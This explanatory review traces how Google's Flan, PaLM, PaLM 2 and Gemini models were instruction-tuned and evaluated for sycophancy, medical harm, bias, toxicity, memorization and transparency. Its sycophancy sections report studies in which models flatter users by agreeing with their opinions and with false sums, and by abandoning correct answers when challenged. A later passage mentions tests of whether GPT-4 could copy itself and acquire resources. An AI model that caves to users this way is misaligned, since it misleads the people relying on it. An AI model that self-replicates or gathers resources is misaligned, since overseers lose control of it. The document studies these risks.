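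An independent test of the larger 2022 Flan data found a similar weakness. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) tuned Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model separately on each of 12 datasets. The Flan version had the best MMLU score, 50.6%. But when GPT-4 judged answers to open-ended requests, it rated the Flan version above an older OpenAI model only 3.2% of the time. The version tuned on ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots, scored 49.3% on MMLU and was rated above the OpenAI model 70.5% of the time.

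Part of that gap arises because the judge, GPT-4, tends to favor long and varied answers, and the answers in the Flan data were on average less than a tenth as long as those in ShareGPT. But a very short answer is often useless to someone who wants a plan or a draft letter, and a multiple-choice test such as MMLU could not have revealed that problem.

Longpre and colleagues worked without human feedback because little of that data was public and training on it can lower scores on conventional tasks. OpenAI had seen such losses but recovered most of them by mixing ordinary text back into the training.

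Training on preferences doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. When a prompt explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. A model that has learned to go along with requests may also accept false premises in them. When InstructGPT was asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories.

### Sycophancy in PaLM and Flan-PaLM

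Sycophancy is the tendency to repeat a user's opinion whether or not it is right. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, measured it in PaLM and Flan-PaLM with questions from an earlier study of Anthropic's models. Each prompt described an invented person, revealing their opinion, then asked a multiple-choice question about politics, philosophy or language research. The researchers used 1,000 prompts for each subject and calculated the share of answers that matched the person's view. When they removed the opinions, the models did not favour the answers that would have matched them, so the opinions must have caused the agreement.

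Agreement with users' opinions rose by 19.8% from the 8-billion-parameter PaLM to the 62-billion version, and by a further 10.0% to the 540-billion version. Instruction tuning increased it at every size, by 26.0% on average for the smallest model. The researchers suspect that the models did not learn from the Flan data to distinguish a user's opinion from a user's instruction. They had no firm explanation for the effect of size, though larger models may be better at identifying which option fits the person described.

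Agreeing with someone on a disputed question isn't clearly a mistake, so the researchers also wrote 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Without an opinion in the prompt, every Flan-PaLM model except the smallest rejected the sums nearly every time. When the prompt came from a supposed mathematics professor who agreed with the sum, the models tended to switch and agree. In early trials, ChatGPT and Google's chatbot Bard showed little sycophancy, possibly because of their additional training or hidden instructions.

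The researchers' remedy was to tune the models further on artificial examples in which the user's opinion had no bearing on the right answer. They turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets into true or false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment, and added an invented user who agreed or disagreed with each one.

The researchers also removed any claim that the model misclassified when no opinion was present. If a model can't classify a claim as true or false, the correct answers are effectively random to it, and training on them can't teach it that a claim's truth is separate from opinions about it. In tests, the 62-billion-parameter model scored almost perfectly on the false sums with this filter and behaved erratically without it.

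After about six hours of this tuning on 512 chips, the largest Flan-PaLM rejected nearly all the false sums, regardless of what the professor thought. The medium-sized models did equally well, and their MMLU scores did not drop. The smallest model got worse and agreed with every false sum.

The remedy had much less effect on the opinion questions, where agreement fell by 4.7% to 10.0%, depending on the model. The smallest model's agreement fell by 8.8%, about a third of what instruction tuning had added. The researchers tested only false sums, so a model that had learned always to disagree would have scored perfectly on them. They had also tried true sums, but the models, especially the small ones, could not reliably recognise these as true even without an opinion in the prompt.

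### Where in training sycophancy arises

PaLM showed sycophancy without preference training, which many researchers blame for the behaviour because people tend to reward answers that agree with them. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (October 2026) argue that "sycophancy" covers two behaviours that arise at different stages of training. They tested 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from before instruction tuning to final release.

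Their method separates how hard a suggestion pushes a model from how firmly the model held its answer. The model's lead is the logarithm of the probability of its own answer minus the logarithm of the probability of the suggested one. The push is the amount by which a suggestion reduces that lead:

push = lead before − lead after

Suppose a model assigns 90% probability to its own answer and 5% to another option. Its lead is ln(90/5), or about 2.9. If a user suggests the other option and the probabilities become 60% and 30%, the lead drops by about 2.2, to 0.7, and the model keeps its answer. A model that started with a lead of only 0.7 would have switched after the same drop. Counting changed answers would therefore make the first model look more independent, although the suggestion moved both equally.

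By this measure, every model already deferred to claims in the prompt before instruction tuning. These models also gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong, and later training mostly kept that order. But some of this was a cruder response than deference, since merely mentioning that B was an option had at least half the effect of a professor saying that B was correct.

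Results were different when the user objected with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Models without instruction tuning mostly kept their answers, but every later version gave in more often, even on answers it had held firmly. The increase began with supervised tuning, the stage that corresponds to Flan, before any preference training. Preference training then reduced how often models gave in in one family and increased it in another.

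Yao and colleagues note that the PaLM study measured only the first behaviour, which fits its finding of sycophancy in untuned models. Sycophancy was also easy to find with the opinion questions, because the PaLM models favoured neither answer when they weren't given a user's view, so even a weak influence could decide the answer.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (November 2026), Yang, Zehr and colleagues repeated the opinion questions on three families of small open models. Models with only basic training sided with the user 71% to 72% of the time, compared with 80% to 92% for models after supervised tuning. Across three tests of sycophancy, preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Other AI models that had gone through preference training wrote much of the supervised data, so the preferences may have had an indirect effect.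 That can hardly explain Flan-PaLM's sycophancy, since Flan paired existing datasets with instructions written by people.

Neither study tested models anywhere near PaLM's size. Yao and colleagues also read only the first letter of multiple-choice answers, so their results don't cover models that reason before they reply.

### Clinicians' ratings of medical answers

Medicine gave Google a more practical test of what instruction tuning had left undone. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, report that Flan-PaLM scored 67.6% on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, more than 17 percentage points above the previous best. They then had it answer 140 questions of the kind that members of the public ask, and compared its answers with those of clinicians. They also tested Med-PaLM, a version of Flan-PaLM with light extra tuning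 on a few model answers that clinicians had helped to choose. Other clinicians rated the answers without knowing who or what had written them:

| Share of answers | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| In line with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| Could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Left out important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| Contained wrong or inappropriate content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |

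Raters judged nearly a third of Flan-PaLM's answers potentially harmful, despite its record exam score. The extra tuning brought Med-PaLM's answers close to the clinicians' on potential harm and agreement with scientific consensus. However, Med-PaLM's answers contained wrong or inappropriate content slightly more often than Flan-PaLM's, probably because they were longer, and about 13 times as often as the clinicians'.

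Only one clinician rated each answer, and the harm ratings were guesses about what might happen if somebody acted on the advice. Singhal and colleagues concluded that the models were not ready for clinical use.

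## PaLM 2 and the reporting of bias, toxicity and memorization, 2022 to Gemini

Google's safety reporting on the PaLM models centred on general tests of bias, toxicity and memorization because people may use a general language model for almost anything. This makes such a model harder to assess than Flan-PaLM's medical answers, which clinicians could rate for harm because they knew what the answers were for.

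Google published PaLM in April 2022 with a datasheet, which documents what a dataset contains and where it came from, and a model card, which describes a model's intended uses, tests and limits. According to Narang and Chowdhery's announcement, the PaLM paper also contained benchmark results and analyses of bias and other risks in the training data and the model's output. The paper included a study of memorization at different model sizes, which the announcement doesn't mention.

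### The "Stochastic Parrots" dispute

A little over a year earlier, Google had parted with Timnit Gebru, lead author of the original proposal for datasheets, and Margaret Mitchell, lead author of the one for model cards. Together they had run Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 they and several colleagues, including the linguist Emily Bender, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They warned about the money and energy needed to train ever larger language models, and about biases hidden in datasets too large for anyone to examine. They also argued that such models piece together likely sequences of words without understanding meaning, so their fluent text can mislead readers.

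Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper from a conference or remove the names of Google employees. Gebru replied that she would plan to leave after a transition period unless Google explained the request and addressed her other concerns. On 2 December 2020 Google told her it was accepting her resignation. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean told staff that the paper had ignored relevant research and fell short of Google's standard for publication. In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell, saying she had broken its rules by moving confidential files out of the company. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about discrimination and about Gebru's dismissal.

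"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" had warned about models like PaLM, which was very large and trained partly on text from the web. Gebru, Mitchell and their colleagues had asked developers to choose their training data more selectively and to document it carefully. Google documented PaLM's data to some extent.

### What the tests measure and miss

One common test of gender bias has a model work out who a pronoun refers to. In "The engineer told the customer that she had finished the repair", "she" is the engineer, who did the repair, and the answer would be the same if the pronoun were "he". If a model gets 90% of such sentences right when the pronoun fits the stereotype for the job, and 60% when it doesn't, the 30-point gap is a sign of bias that an overall score of 75% would hide.

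The gap can also mislead. A model that always guesses gets about half of each group right, so it has no gap and appears unbiased. A model that does well on the test may still write stories in which every engineer is a man, because resolving a pronoun and inventing a character are different tasks.

To measure toxicity, researchers usually give a model the beginning of a sentence and have it write many continuations. They run each continuation through a classifier, a program that estimates how likely readers are to find a text rude or abusive. The result depends heavily on how they count. Suppose 2% of a model's continuations are toxic, and the researchers collect 25 for each prompt. If the continuations are independent of each other and equally risky for every prompt, the chance that a prompt produces at least one toxic continuation is

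1 − 0.98^25 ≈ 40%.

The same model could therefore have a toxicity rate of 2% in one paper and 40% in another.

The classifiers also make mistakes. *Google Research, 2022 & beyond* (Croak, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that wrongly treats "I am a man" and "I am a lesbian" differently. A model could then get a worse score just for mentioning lesbians. Whether a comment is toxic can also depend on the comment it replies to, and Google released a dataset of 10,000 posts to help researchers study this. Dangerous advice in polite language usually passes a toxicity test, because the classifier responds to offensive wording.

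In a memorization test, researchers give the model the opening of a passage from its training data and check whether it continues the passage word for word. Repeating the test with models of several sizes shows whether larger models memorize more. Exact matches are easy to count, but the count misses copies with one word changed. It also does not separate harmless text, such as a standard software licence, from text that is a privacy problem, such as somebody's home address.

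Narang and Chowdhery acknowledged that general tests were not enough, writing that "domain- and task-specific analysis is essential" for judging and reducing possible harms. The caveat was reasonable, but it left much of this work to whoever later built something with the model.

Croak also reports, without giving figures, that instruction tuning brought many improvements on Google's "Responsible AI" benchmarks. Tests of bias and toxicity would not have detected sycophancy, which instruction tuning increased in PaLM.

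### PaLM 2's design and products

Google announced PaLM 2 on 10 May 2023. Google's *Introducing PaLM 2* (2023) lists four sizes, named Gecko, Otter, Bison and Unicorn from smallest to largest. Gecko was small enough to run on a phone without an internet connection.

Google's product page, *PaLM 2*, attributes the model's improvement over PaLM to three changes: compute-optimal scaling, which DeepMind had recommended with Chinchilla; an improved mixture of training data; and an updated architecture, with training on a variety of tasks. *Google Research at I/O 2023* (Manyika and Dean, 2023) adds instruction tuning.

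PaLM 2's training text covered more than 100 languages, while PaLM's had been mostly English. The new data included parallel text (the same passage in two languages), which helps a model learn to translate. Google also added scientific papers and web pages with mathematical expressions, similar to the material it had used for Minerva.

Google did not publish PaLM 2's size. CNBC reported that it had 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion training tokens, according to Computing's *Google's new AI training data fivefold larger than predecessors*. If those figures are right, PaLM 2 had about 10.6 training tokens per parameter, up from 1.4 for PaLM but still below the 20 that DeepMind used for Chinchilla and recommended as a rule.

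Compute-optimal scaling would recommend following PaLM with a smaller model trained on more text, although *Computing* presents the larger dataset as casting doubt on Google's statements. By the reported figures, training PaLM 2 would have taken almost three times as much computation as training PaLM (6 × 340 billion parameters × 3.6 trillion tokens, or about 7.3 × 10^24 operations), so Google's claim of greater efficiency can hold only for running the model.

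Running costs mattered because Google was putting PaLM 2 into more than 25 products and features. The model helped people write in Gmail and Google Docs, and outside developers could pay to send it prompts from their own programs through the PaLM API. Google tuned separate versions for programming (Codey), medicine (Med-PaLM 2) and security (Sec-PaLM). The chatbot Bard was by then available in 180 countries. Manyika and Dean write that Google had also trained Bard on human feedback, so tests of PaLM 2 alone could not establish how safely Bard would behave.

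### Google's safety work on PaLM 2

Google's product page lists several measures, including removing duplicate documents from the training data to reduce memorization. This works because each copy of a passage pushes the model's parameters towards the same wording. It does not prevent the model from memorizing a passage that appears only once.

Google also analysed how the training data represented people. Such an analysis might record how often the text mentions different groups and which words appear near them. It can help explain a model's biases, but it reduces them only if developers act on the findings.

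PaLM 2 was better than earlier models at recognising toxic text in several languages. This is useful for moderating comments but doesn't prevent the model from writing toxic text itself, so Google also built in some control over toxic output. The page doesn't explain how this control works. One common method is to label part of the training text by how toxic it is. Developers can then put the label for harmless text in a prompt, which makes the model more likely to write harmless text.

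Google tested PaLM 2 for harm and bias in dialogue, classification, translation and question answering, and developed new tests for toxic language and for bias linked to words for social groups. This partly provided the task-specific analysis that Narang and Chowdhery had called for. Translation, for example, has its own risks. Turkish uses one pronoun for "he" and "she", so a model translating a Turkish sentence about a doctor into English often has to choose between them, and a biased model tends to choose "he".

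However, the list is organised by task rather than subject, so a test of general question answering may miss errors that matter only in medicine or law. The page also includes no results, so it shows which harms Google looked for but not how often PaLM 2 produced them.

### The 2023 transparency index

In October 2023, researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton published *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2023), which scored ten developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they had made public about their main model. Two researchers scored each indicator separately, agreeing 85% of the time and settling the other cases by discussion. Eight of the ten companies then contested particular scores, but Google did not.

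| Points | Available | PaLM 2 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company built the model | 32 | 6 | 7 | 14 | 7.2 |
| The model itself | 33 | 15 | 20 | 22 | 14.1 |
| Distribution and use | 35 | 19 | 21 | 18 | 15.7 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 48 | 54 | 37 |

These totals measure disclosure, not safety. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) explains that a company still gets the point if it discloses that it pays its data workers badly. The index also weights every indicator equally, so Google got one point for disclosing that PaLM 2 takes text as input and one for evaluating unintended harms, although the second is far more informative.

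PaLM 2 scored lowest on disclosure of how Google had built it. Google got points for describing the stages of training and how it had prepared the data, among other things. It got none for disclosing the amount of data, its sources, any copyrighted or personal material in it, or who had worked on it, or for disclosing the computation, energy or type of hardware used in training. A year earlier, Google had published PaLM's parameter count and the number of chips used to train it. PaLM 2 was in far more products, but the public knew less about how Google had made it. Most of the industry was no more open, since eight of the ten companies did not disclose their model's size.

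Google did much better on distribution and use. It had published terms of service, data protection rules, a record of changes and a policy for retiring old versions. But neither Google nor any other company disclosed how many people used its model or which parts of the economy relied on it.

Google was also much more open about what PaLM 2 could do than about what could go wrong. It met four of the five indicators on capabilities and two of the seven on risks:

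| Indicator | PaLM 2 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described the risks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Demonstrated the risks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluated unintended harms, such as bias | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outsiders could repeat the evaluation of unintended harms | Yes | No | Yes |
| Evaluated several kinds of deliberate misuse | No | No | No |
| Outsiders could repeat an evaluation of misuse | No | Yes | No |
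| Third parties evaluated the risks | No | Yes | No |

Google earned its two points for the kind of testing it had done since PaLM. Only Google and Meta, which made Llama 2, got credit for evaluating unintended harms, and outsiders could repeat both companies' evaluations. Google did better than OpenAI on this narrower question, though Google's total score was lower.

### Dangerous capabilities

Bias and toxicity tests mostly concern harm that a model causes by accident. A person might also use a model to plan a cyberattack or make a weapon, and a capable enough model might take harmful actions that nobody asked for. Developers test for these risks by checking whether the model has the skills needed to do such things.

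OpenAI had reported on such risks before PaLM 2 came out, in the system card it published with GPT-4 in March 2023. The card described how outside experts had probed the model for help with weapons and cyberattacks. An independent group had also examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources. In much of this work, experts experimented with the model rather than measuring results on a fixed test, which may be why Bommasani and colleagues gave OpenAI points for describing and demonstrating risks but not for a full evaluation of misuse.

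Google's launch post and product page for PaLM 2 mention no tests of this kind, although Google may have run some without publishing them. The gap is most noticeable for Sec-PaLM, which Google promoted as able to explain what malicious scripts do. Such explanations help defenders but can also help attackers, so a published test of misuse would have been useful.

### From PaLM 2 to Gemini

In spring 2023 Google combined its Brain research team with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind. The new unit was already training Gemini when Google announced PaLM 2. Google said then that it would release Gemini once it had fine-tuned the model and "rigorously tested" it for safety.

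Pichai and Hassabis announced Gemini on 6 December 2023 in *Introducing Gemini*, and Google began moving Bard from PaLM 2 to Gemini the same day. According to Cyprus Mail's *Alphabet unveils long awaited Gemini AI model* (2023), Eli Collins of Google DeepMind told reporters that Gemini was more capable than the company's earlier, larger models and significantly cheaper to run. Google later closed the PaLM API, so developers using it had to switch to another model.

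The average transparency score rose from 37 to 58 on the same 100 indicators in the next edition of the index, Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). Much of the rise came from a change in method. The researchers asked companies to submit reports instead of searching for public information themselves, as they had in 2023, and each company disclosed new information on about 17 indicators on average.

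In 2025 the average score fell back to about 41. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored Google on Gemini 2.5 and placed it in the middle group of companies, six points below its 2024 result. The new index kept only nine indicators unchanged, adapted 36 from old ones and added 55, so Google's six-point drop is weak evidence that it had become more secretive.

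The new rules most clearly affected the scoring of basic facts about a model. In 2023 Google got separate points for disclosing PaLM 2's input type, output type and architecture, even though it withheld the model's size. Under the 2025 rules a company must disclose all four to get a single point. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists Google among six companies that met none of the indicators on model information. Part of this drop is because the index no longer gave credit for partial answers.

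Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Google published the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 significantly late. British lawmakers questioned the delay because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents. A late model card is much less useful because people have to decide whether to rely on the model before they can read about its tests and limits.

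Google DeepMind still publishes model cards, including one for a robotics model in July 2026. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that developers of the most advanced models now rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks. It also finds that improving a model in one respect can make it worse in another, as when better privacy reduces fairness, and that researchers lack the standardized data to track either over time.
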